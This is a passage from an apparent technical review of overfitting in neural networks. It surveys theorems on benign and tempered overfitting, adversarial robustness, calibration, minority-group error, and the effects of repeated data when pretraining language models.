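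In simulations with five classes and 100 examples of each, the network reached nearly optimal accuracy with almost no signal, provided the noise differed enough between classes. So the "noise" also carried information about the label. The simulations didn't meet the theorem's conditions, which imply that the noise must vary in more directions than the square of the number of examples, or 250,000 here, and that there must be many more hidden units than examples. The simulations used only 1,000 dimensions and 100 hidden units for 500 examples.

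Xu and Chen then ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by how much each contributed to the variation within its class. Removing the highest-ranked images lowered accuracy much more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. Like Feldman and Zhang's experiments, this comparison does not separate the benefit of memorising the images from the benefit of having them in the training set. Neither the theory nor these experiments include deliberately flipped labels. They help explain why fitting unusual but correctly labelled images can be useful, but they don't show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

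### Attention

Attention is the basic component of transformers, the networks behind modern language models. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the tokens in its input, such as words or patches of an image. Training adjusts which tokens get the most weight. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* that a simple attention model can overfit benignly after only two steps of gradient descent. In their setup, one token in each input holds the signal, the others hold noise, and a small share of the labels are wrong.

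After the second step, the model weights the tokens differently in correctly and wrongly labelled training examples. With two tokens and the weakest signal the theorem allows, at least 97% of the weight goes to the noise token when the label is wrong. When the label is correct, at least half can stay on the signal token. The model can therefore fit a wrong label using that example's noise and still use the signal to classify new examples. The clean test error goes to zero as n and d grow.

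The theorem requires the signal-to-noise ratio to be at least a constant divided by √n. Magen and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator also overfits benignly above a threshold of this order and generalises poorly below it. The number of dimensions must again exceed about n² log n. The two-step result also requires the learning rate to be within a window only 2% wide, though in their experiments smaller learning rates gave the same behaviour after more steps.

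Around the same time, Jiang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer using data with no wrong labels. Magen and colleagues argue that wrong labels are essential in this kind of study, because without them a perfect fit need not conflict with good predictions.

### Proofs of tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Kornowski and colleagues proved that overfitting in the same kind of network can be tempered when the input has one dimension and benign when it has very many. In their task, the correct label is always +1, and each training label flips with probability p. A ReLU network with one hidden layer trains until it fits every label, then continues towards a solution that satisfies the mathematical conditions for the widest margin. That solution may not have the widest margin overall, or even among similar solutions.

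When the inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, the clean error ends up between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p, whatever the network's width. If the solution has the widest margin among similar solutions, the error is proportional to p. This is because, when a training point mislabelled −1 has two neighbours labelled +1, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at that point to +1 at the next. The output crosses zero halfway, so the network is wrong on the half of the gap nearest the mislabelled point, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule would be.

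The high-dimensional result assumes that the inputs lie on a sphere and that d is greater than about n² log² n. If p is small enough and the solution's margin is close enough to the maximum, the clean error falls exponentially as d grows. The network can use its bias terms, constants added inside each hidden unit, to output +1 by default, and can fit the wrong labels because the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. Without bias terms, overfitting is catastrophic for a network with two hidden units, since fitting a single wrong label gives it a clean error of at least 50%.

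They also tested dimensions between these extremes, using 500 or 2,000 training examples and 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions. The clean error fell gradually from about p towards zero as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of examples. For 500 examples, the theorem requires more than 250,000 dimensions, so benign overfitting seems to start well before the proof applies. But when nearly half the labels were wrong, the clean error stayed far above zero even with 10,000 dimensions.

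In regression, whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic can depend on how one measures the error. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit noisy numerical labels using the smallest possible weights. They proved that overfitting is tempered with high probability under average absolute error, but catastrophic under average squared error.

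Both can be true of the same curve because squaring gives rare, large errors much more weight. If a curve is wrong by 1,000 on a thousandth of the inputs and correct elsewhere, its average absolute error is 1 and its average squared error is 1,000. Joshi and colleagues also found catastrophic overfitting when they averaged over all possible training sets, a result that a few very bad training sets can cause. Whether a network's overfitting is "tempered" therefore depends on how its error is measured.

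Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied deep networks with at least 16 layers. The inputs, weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. A teacher network of limited size produces the correct labels, and each label then flips with probability ε. To choose a network that fits all the labels, they either took the one with the fewest weights or drew weights at random until a network fit.

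With both methods, the expected error on noisy labels tends to 2ε(1−ε), which is 32% when 20% of labels are wrong. This is the same limit as for the one-nearest-neighbour rule in the mango example. The theorem gives a lower bound as well as an upper one, so it rules out benign overfitting in this setting. If the chance of a wrong label varies from input to input, only an upper bound applies, about 39% when 20% of labels are wrong on average.

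The proof counts the bits a network needs to record which labels are wrong, about 0.72 per example when 20% of labels are flipped. Harel and colleagues construct a network that records this with about 0.72 one-bit weights per example, plus relatively few weights to copy the teacher. The smallest interpolating network can be no larger than this one, so they can work out how the smallest network's predictions depend on the wrong labels.

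Neither way of choosing a network involves gradient descent. The result for random weights is therefore relevant to Wilson's view that networks generalise well mainly because good solutions take up most of the available space. Even if that is true with correct labels, a randomly chosen network of this type shows tempered overfitting when labels are noisy. But the networks are unusual, and Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

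### Checking the conditions against image datasets

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an ImageNet image resized to 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203. The table shows how many training images each condition would allow, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Condition | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| d greater than n | at most 3,071 | at most 268,202 |
| d greater than n² | at most 55 | at most 517 |
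| d greater than n⁴ | at most 7 | at most 22 |
| n greater than d² | at least 9.4 million | at least 72 billion |
| Actual number of training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |

The first row corresponds to the theorem by Karhadkar and colleagues. The second corresponds to those by Frei, Kornowski, Magen and their colleagues, and the third to the one by Cao and colleagues with q = 3, leaving out the width of the network. The fourth row comes from Harel and colleagues, whose theorem needs many examples relative to the number of inputs. (Their inputs are single bits, so a real colour image would count as having even more of them.)

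Neither dataset meets any of these conditions, because both have too many images for the proofs of benign overfitting and too few for the proof of tempered overfitting in deep networks. Harel and colleagues observe that all the earlier proofs of benign overfitting they review require more input dimensions than training examples. The newer *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) has a similar requirement for linear models. Its condition for the minimum-norm interpolator can hold only if the inputs contain more noise directions than there are examples.

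Networks may still overfit benignly on photographs despite these mismatches, because most of the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the experiments by Kornowski and colleagues found nearly benign behaviour with far fewer than n² dimensions. But the proofs can't explain good results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Karhadkar and colleagues criticise the earlier theorems for this, saying that the n² requirement "highly restricts" how well they explain what happens in practice.

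### Whether to count pixels, features or parameters

The number of pixels is also a poor measure of the independent variation in a dataset. Enlarging every ImageNet photograph to 654 × 654 pixels would give each one more colour values than there are training images but add no information. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so real photographs probably have fewer useful noise directions than pixels.

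A defender of the theorems could reply that the relevant dimension is the number of features the network computes, or the number of its parameters. In a linear model, the directions that absorb noise are directions in feature space, and there can be more features than original measurements. The kernel with narrow spikes, for example, overfits benignly even when the inputs have few dimensions. Wen and colleagues also found that wider networks lost less accuracy late in training on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, although the number of pixels was the same.

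An experiment on pretrained networks also gives the reply some support. In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024), Sakamoto and Sato took ViT, an image model, and BERT, a language model, and retrained only the final attention layer on small datasets with 10% wrong labels. They judged one case closer to benign than to harmful overfitting. The earlier layers had already learned features from other data, so the last layer did not have to work directly with pixels or words. Because the datasets were all small, the experiment cannot show whether the excess risk would vanish as the data grow.

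Other evidence suggests that extra parameters alone do not make overfitting benign. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units on the same task, using 500 examples with 250, 2,000 or 10,000 dimensions. The wider network had 60 times as many parameters, but its noise profiles were almost the same. Their theorem for one-dimensional inputs also gives tempered overfitting at any width that can fit the data. In the analysis by Mallinar and colleagues, even an infinitely wide ReLU network that behaves like a kernel machine has tempered overfitting when the input dimension is fixed.

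Counting parameters instead of pixels would still not satisfy the n² condition. Wen and colleagues' networks had roughly ten million parameters, while the square of the number of CIFAR-10 training images is 2.5 billion.

The case for learned features is harder to settle, because they can help or hurt. A network that represents each photograph's details separately could fit a wrong label without affecting other predictions. But training also tends to give different photographs of frogs similar representations, which would make it easier for one frog's wrong label to affect predictions for the others. If networks usually learned features that isolate wrong labels, their noise profiles on CIFAR-10 should be nearly flat. But the profiles Mallinar and colleagues measured rose almost in step with the share of wrong labels.

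## Harms that average test accuracy does not show

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. A classifier can have low average error and still misclassify inputs that someone has altered slightly, give users misleading confidence scores, or do poorly on kinds of examples that were rare in training. Interpolation causes some of these failures but only occurs alongside others.

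### Small changes to the input

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The adversarial error at radius r is the chance that a new input has at least one misclassified point within distance r. Unlike ordinary test error, which depends on how much of the input space the classifier gets wrong, adversarial error depends on how close the nearest misclassified point is.

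In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue that memorised wrong labels can raise adversarial error a lot while barely affecting ordinary error. Take an ideal spiked-smooth classifier for the mangoes, which is wrong only at the mislabelled records themselves. Its clean error is zero. But suppose a dishonest seller can shift a mango's position in the square by 0.01. The seller can then move any mango within 0.01 of a mislabelled record onto that record. If mangoes are spread evenly over the square, these are the shares at risk:

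| Records | 1% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 27% | 99.8% |

More data makes things worse, because the mislabelled records fill the square more densely.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose small balls of radius ρ cover a share c of the data, each ball contains only one class, and all the balls are about equally likely. With enough data, every ball contains a mislabelled training example, and every input in the ball is within 2ρ of that example. Any classifier that fits all the labels then has an adversarial error of at least c at radius 2ρ. If 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough for this bound to hold with 95% probability.

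One test of this idea used 4,000 training images, made by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST. A plain network was trained on these images with some of the labels flipped. When the added noise was faint, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the flipped labels, and both ordinary and adversarial test error stayed low. With stronger noise, it fitted every label, and at one noise level adversarial error jumped while ordinary error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates. On the full MNIST dataset, randomising more of the labels also raised adversarial error much faster than ordinary error.

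Early stopping reduced the harm. In the two-digit experiment, most of the successful attacks produced inputs that the network represented much like mislabelled training images. There were far fewer such attacks at iteration 20, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, than at iteration 160.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, also discourages memorisation, but only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomised labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

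Wrong labels only partly explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorising such labels can account for. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens their theorem, but its experiments show that human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones at the same rate.

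### Whether a better interpolating method would help

The linear model that overfits most benignly is also vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in its input. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 mango records has 100,000 faint measurements, each with variance 0.0001, so their total variance S is 10. The weights that absorb the copyist's errors have a combined length of about σ√(n/S), or 10σ. A new mango's measurements point in an unrelated direction, so these weights typically shift its prediction by only about 0.1σ. But an attacker who chooses the direction can shift the prediction by a full σ with a change of length 0.1, about 3% of the measurements' usual length.

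Benign overfitting also requires S to be small compared with n, so the attacker's influence, which grows with n/S, increases as the conditions for benign overfitting are met. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the minimum-norm solution is always vulnerable to adversarial attack in the benign setting. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small.

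*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that no way of interpolating is safe from adversarial attack in regression with noisy labels and a smooth true function. Unlike the results above, its bound applies to every method that fits the labels exactly or nearly so. With n examples, d input dimensions and an attack radius of r, interpolation adds an error of order nr^d. Here nr^d is roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach. Once that number is about 1 or more, the worst-case error no longer goes to zero. With a fixed r, the error eventually grows as data are added, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

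"Mild" interpolation was found to be harmless, but "mild" here means that the model may miss each label by up to a multiple of √(log n). That is about the size of the largest error among n noisy labels, so such a model hardly has to fit the noise.

Their simulations show the difference between ordinary and adversarial error. They used 80 noisy training examples of the true function x³ − x, and the attacker could move an input by 0.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives median squared errors.

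| Method | Fits the noise? | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, pulled to within 0.3 of each label | Nearly | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weights at the data | Yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | Yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | Yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second and third methods look almost as good as the first until someone attacks them. Interpolation clearly causes this vulnerability in this case, because the first two methods differ only at the training points.

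Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating neural networks cannot achieve the best possible robustness, whatever their design. This result is weaker for photographs than it sounds, because it depends on nr^d, where n is the number of training examples, r is the attack radius and d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a typical attack radius of 8/255, nr^d is practically zero. The theorem assumes that inputs are spread over the whole space, and photographs are not. However, Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence that image classes are well separated, so a typical attack is unlikely to work by moving a test photograph onto a mislabelled one. If wrong labels make image networks vulnerable, each must affect predictions for images well away from the one it is attached to.

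High dimensions also explain why some proofs reach the opposite conclusion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial risk, if the attacks are moderate. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. The attack must be smaller than the signal that separates the classes. Once it is as large as the signal, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%.

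The transformer result is limited evidence about noise because all the labels in its data model are correct. The result also requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples, and the synthetic experiments used at most 22 training examples. It shows that a perfect fit and robustness can coexist, which Sanyal and colleagues' theorem allows when there are no wrong labels.

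### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, an attack program searches at each step for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, and the network then trains on the changed images. Robust error is the network's error rate under such attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error falls early in training and then rises substantially, which they call robust overfitting. In the table, the attacker may change every colour value by up to the stated amount.

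| Dataset | Allowed change | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

(For ImageNet, they continued training networks that other researchers had released, and the final error varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch.)

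Rice and colleagues added no wrong labels, so this harm appears on the same clean benchmarks where ordinary training seems safe. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust training error still falling while test performance gets worse, so the decline begins before interpolation, when the network has not yet fitted all the altered images. The same paper shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is fairly mild when the allowed change is 2/255 and worse for larger changes. One explanation it lists is a form of label noise, which would fit this pattern because an altered image keeps its original label even if the label now describes it less well.

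Early stopping works well here. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet18, and got a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the best epoch with the test set itself gave 46.7%. Other safeguards did less when training ran to the end. The best weight decay setting gave 55.2%, and cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, gave 48.8%. Adding 500,000 extra images labelled by another network gave 47.1% on average at the end of training, and 40.2% at the best epoch.

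Early stopping also made some of the field's earlier progress look smaller. TRADES, a more elaborate method than plain adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping plain adversarial training early, and found that the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% if training continued.

Making the network wider lowered robust error at both the best and the last epoch, with the usual double descent curve, but at every width the error was still much higher at the last epoch than at the best one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls this problem, known as robust overfitting, a central failure mode, and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly fix it.

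### Confidence and test loss

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, and training minimises a loss that depends on those probabilities. For each example, the standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. This loss can rise on test data while accuracy improves. Suppose a two-class network is equally confident in all its answers:

| | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Test loss | Test loss after rescaling |
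|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier epoch | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Later epoch | 92% | 99.9% | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The later network makes fewer mistakes, but each one adds about 6.9 to the total loss instead of 2.3 because the network assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers. It is also badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Researchers measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The error is 0 for the earlier epoch and 7.9 percentage points for the later one.

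Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration error also grew as they made networks deeper or wider, and shrank as they increased weight decay, even past the point where accuracy was best. They suggest that large networks do overfit, but that this harms their predicted probabilities rather than their accuracy.

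Interpolation is a plausible cause of overconfidence, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. However, Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality", and models can also be overconfident without memorising their training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a proof that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

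Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. It divides the network's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class. In the example, dividing the later network's scores by about 2.8 lowers its confidence to 92% and its loss to 0.28, which is below the earlier network's loss. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found that calibration error in its model peaked near the interpolation threshold, but the peak disappeared after temperature scaling.

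Stopping training at the lowest test loss, as is usually advised, would give the less accurate network in the example. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates the loss into calibration error, which rescaling can fix, and refinement error, which it can't. These generally reach their minimums at different times, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimises neither. The paper recommends stopping when the loss after rescaling is lowest, and reports that this gives lower test loss across several architectures and types of data. A rise in test loss is therefore weak evidence of harmful overfitting unless it persists after rescaling.

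The link between size and overconfidence is weaker in newer networks. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The most recent, including vision transformers, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images but better calibrated on altered or unusual ones. Using up to 230 times as much pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, so Minderer and colleagues think architecture matters more.

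According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current models are often underconfident. Their calibration error fell as the test images became less like the training images, even though their accuracy got worse. These comparisons show that a large modern network need not be overconfident, but they don't isolate the effect of interpolation because they cover whole families of models trained in different ways.

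### Minority groups

Average accuracy can also hide failures on small groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two image tasks, each with a misleading clue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to recognise blond hair, which was much more common among the women. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. A network that relies on gender or background does well on average but badly on blond men or waterbirds shown on land.

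They trained networks of different sizes and recorded each network's error on the group where it was highest. To help the small groups, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group.

| Dataset | Best small model, worst-group error | Large interpolating models, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models in the table did not fit all the training data. Average test error fell as model size increased in both tasks, so the larger models would have looked better on a graph of that error.

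The weights stopped working because the model interpolates the training data. Giving an example ten times the weight matters only while the model misclassifies it or classifies it with low confidence. A linear classifier that can classify every training example correctly converges to the same widest-margin boundary with or without the weights.

The clue such a model uses then depends on how many examples it would have to memorise with each one. In Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic version, the misleading clue gives the right label for 2,700 of the 3,000 training examples and the wrong label for 300. The reliable clue is noisier, and by itself gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, or 480. A model that uses the misleading clue therefore has to memorise only 300 examples, which takes smaller weights than memorising 480. If the misleading clue were wrong for half the examples, the model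 would have to memorise 1,500, and using the reliable clue would take smaller weights. Consistent with this, larger models did better on the worst group in experiments with balanced groups.

Interpolation is therefore harmful here only when the data are unbalanced and contain a strong misleading clue. Stronger weight penalties lowered worst-group error in large models but raised average error. Discarding data worked better: Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the images.

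The warning about size also applies only when the groups are known in advance. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models without group labels. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, especially if they were pretrained. This is compatible with the earlier result that large models lose the benefit of weighting the groups, because ordinary training doesn't use weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that without weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

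*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised examples to a small share of a network's units. Interfering with those units sharply reduced accuracy on minority examples but barely changed it on majority examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between relying less on a misleading clue and having a low test loss. An engineer who chooses the amount of regularisation by ordinary test loss may therefore leave the model relying on the clue.

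### Changed conditions

A misleading clue becomes more dangerous when a model is used in a new setting. An X-ray classifier might learn to recognise marks left by one hospital's equipment, which don't help diagnose patients elsewhere. One remedy is to train on data from several hospitals and require the classifier to behave the same way for all of them. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that interpolation can make this requirement impossible to meet.

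In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is

x = yμ + yθν + random noise,

where μ is a reliable signal and ν a misleading one. The number θ depends on the hospital and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A good classifier has to ignore ν, because its relation to the label can reverse at the next hospital. Suppose θ is 1 at the first hospital and 0 at the second. The average of y times x is then about μ + ν at the first and μ at the second, so comparing the two hospitals shows which part to ignore.

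An interpolating classifier can't fully use this comparison. To fit each of the first hospital's examples by a margin, it has to use their individual noise. With very many dimensions, it cannot separate that noise from the rest of the example, so it also picks up some of ν from each one. Wald and colleagues prove that for suitable signal strengths, any linear classifier that fits all the data by a margin has an error of at least 50% under the worst value of θ. A classifier that uses only μ would also fit the training data, but no learning method can reliably pick it out from the others that fit.

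Their solution fits a separate classifier for each hospital, then uses held-out data to find a combination that treats the hospitals alike. The second step sets only two numbers, so it can't interpolate. They tested a similar procedure on Waterbirds, aiming for equal rates of missed detections on the two backgrounds. In an ordinary linear classifier, a penalty on the difference between the rates worked until the model had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate. After that, the penalty had almost no effect. In the two-step version, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, however many features there were.

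Interpolation directly causes the failure in this theorem, but the theorem covers only linear classifiers in a particular range of signal strengths. Wald and colleagues also require a margin, because adding special cases for the training points can turn a good classifier into an interpolating one. A nonlinear classifier with very narrow spikes at the training points could therefore fit every label and still ignore the misleading signal almost everywhere. But if some of those labels were wrong, an attacker could exploit the spikes, as in the mango example.

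## Language models, recommenders and image generators in practice

A network usually needs many passes over its training data to fit every example, and some widely used systems are trained with far fewer. Developers have mostly trained large language models with a single pass over the text, and one pass usually works best for models that predict clicks on adverts. When researchers repeat the data, performance on new data often gets worse while the training loss is still falling. The main exception is fine-tuning on small sets of worked solutions, where some models fit every example and perform better as a result.

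### Why a single pass is not interpolation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each token in the training text is therefore the label for one training example. The loss is −ln(p), as for classifiers, so a perfect fit would give every correct token a probability of 1.

In a single pass, the training program measures the loss on each batch of text before adjusting the weights to it, so the training loss is close to a test loss and should not be expected to approach zero. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) estimated that the loss on one collection of web pages would level off at 1.87 however large the model and dataset became. This limit is the equivalent of the Bayes-optimal risk. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives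 to the correct tokens is about 15%.

To fit its training text exactly, a language model would have to store all the information that even the best predictor could not guess, which is about 2.7 bits per token. At the commonly recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, each parameter would have to hold about 54 bits. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, which is too few for an exact fit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models with 2,000 tokens per parameter, which would need about 5,400 bits per parameter.

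Such models have fewer parameters than training examples, so they are not overparameterised either. Their success is not evidence for benign overfitting, even in the weakest sense. They may still memorise passages that appear many times in the training text.

### Early experiments with repeated text

Web text contains duplicates that filters miss, and developers sometimes repeat good sources on purpose. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample.

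The damage was worst at an intermediate amount of repetition. When the sample contained 100 million tokens and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a normal one half its size. A larger sample repeated a few times did little harm, as did a tiny sample repeated many times. The worst results came when the loss on the repeated text was approaching zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can memorise a sample of this size but must use much of its capacity to do so. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, they saw double descent during training.

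Repeating text in the training data did the most harm to copying, which was tested by showing a model the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training text was repeated, test loss rose by no more than if the model had been 15% smaller, but on the copying test some models did as badly as one a third of their size. The experiment shows that fitting a small part of the data almost perfectly can harm predictions on everything else. It doesn't show the effect of fitting incorrect data, because the repeated text was not wrong.

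Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. They summarised their results with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful,

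U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra epochs. By this formula, 4 epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.6, and 64 are worth 16.1. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4.

The formula can't describe overfitting, because its value never falls as R grows. But the loss did rise in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. With 100 million unique tokens, a model with 146 million parameters did best at 59 epochs. Several models trained on that much text did worse at 200 epochs, then improved again with longer training. The researchers excluded most of these runs when fitting the formula, because they expected better regularisation to prevent the rise.

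### Pretraining when text is scarce

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so researchers are again studying how many times to repeat the same text in training. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, held-out loss was lowest after 8 epochs for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and after 4 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. When they trained the 300-million model for longer, its training loss kept falling but its held-out loss rose. The 1.4-billion model also did worse than the 600-million model.

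Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, the best number of epochs doubled and larger models always did better. This supports Muennighoff and colleagues' guess about regularisation, but it isn't evidence that overfitting is harmless, because weight decay discourages a close fit.

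Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm separately from the benefit of extra training. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds

P × R × N/U

to the loss that the model would have had with fresh text. Here N is the number of parameters and P is a constant estimated from the experiments. Doubling the model or halving the text therefore doubles the harm. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

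Training on the same text a second time helps almost as much as training on new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. But heavy repetition can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the cases where they could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run ended with a higher loss. Repeating one section of the data several times before moving to the next also gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

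Another way to reduce the harm is to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues' best single model with 300 million parameters had a held-out loss of 3.57, and an average of eight such models had 3.32. Compared with the best settings for a single model, the best settings for averaging used about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, so each model overfitted more, but the average did better.

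Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain this with a simplified mathematical model. They divide the expected error of an average of E models into two parts:

shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/E.

Averaging across models can't remove the error they share, which comes from the training data and the limits of the method. The rest of the error differs from model to model and shrinks as E, the number of models averaged, grows. In one theoretical analysis, when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the error that differs between models grows late in training even if the labels contain no noise. A rise in held-out loss therefore doesn't prove that memorising the random parts of its text has harmed a language model.

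*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) combined averaging with settings tuned to each model size. On 100 million tokens, the loss was more than 0.15 lower than with earlier recipes, and it kept falling with more computing power.

The table shows when held-out loss was lowest in experiments with ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right. The last two rows come from experiments that compared these models with another kind, described below.

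| Experiment | Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs at lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 100 million | 146 million | 59 |
| Kim and colleagues, usual weight decay | 200 million | 150 and 300 million | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues, usual weight decay | 200 million | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 4 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 150 and 300 million | 16 |
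| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million | One fixed size | About 9 to 14 |
| Chai and Xiong | Same for both sizes | 127 million | About 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | Same for both sizes | 2 billion | About 4 |
| Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* | 100 million | Best of many sizes | 50 |
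| Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* | 3 billion | 600 million | About 28 |

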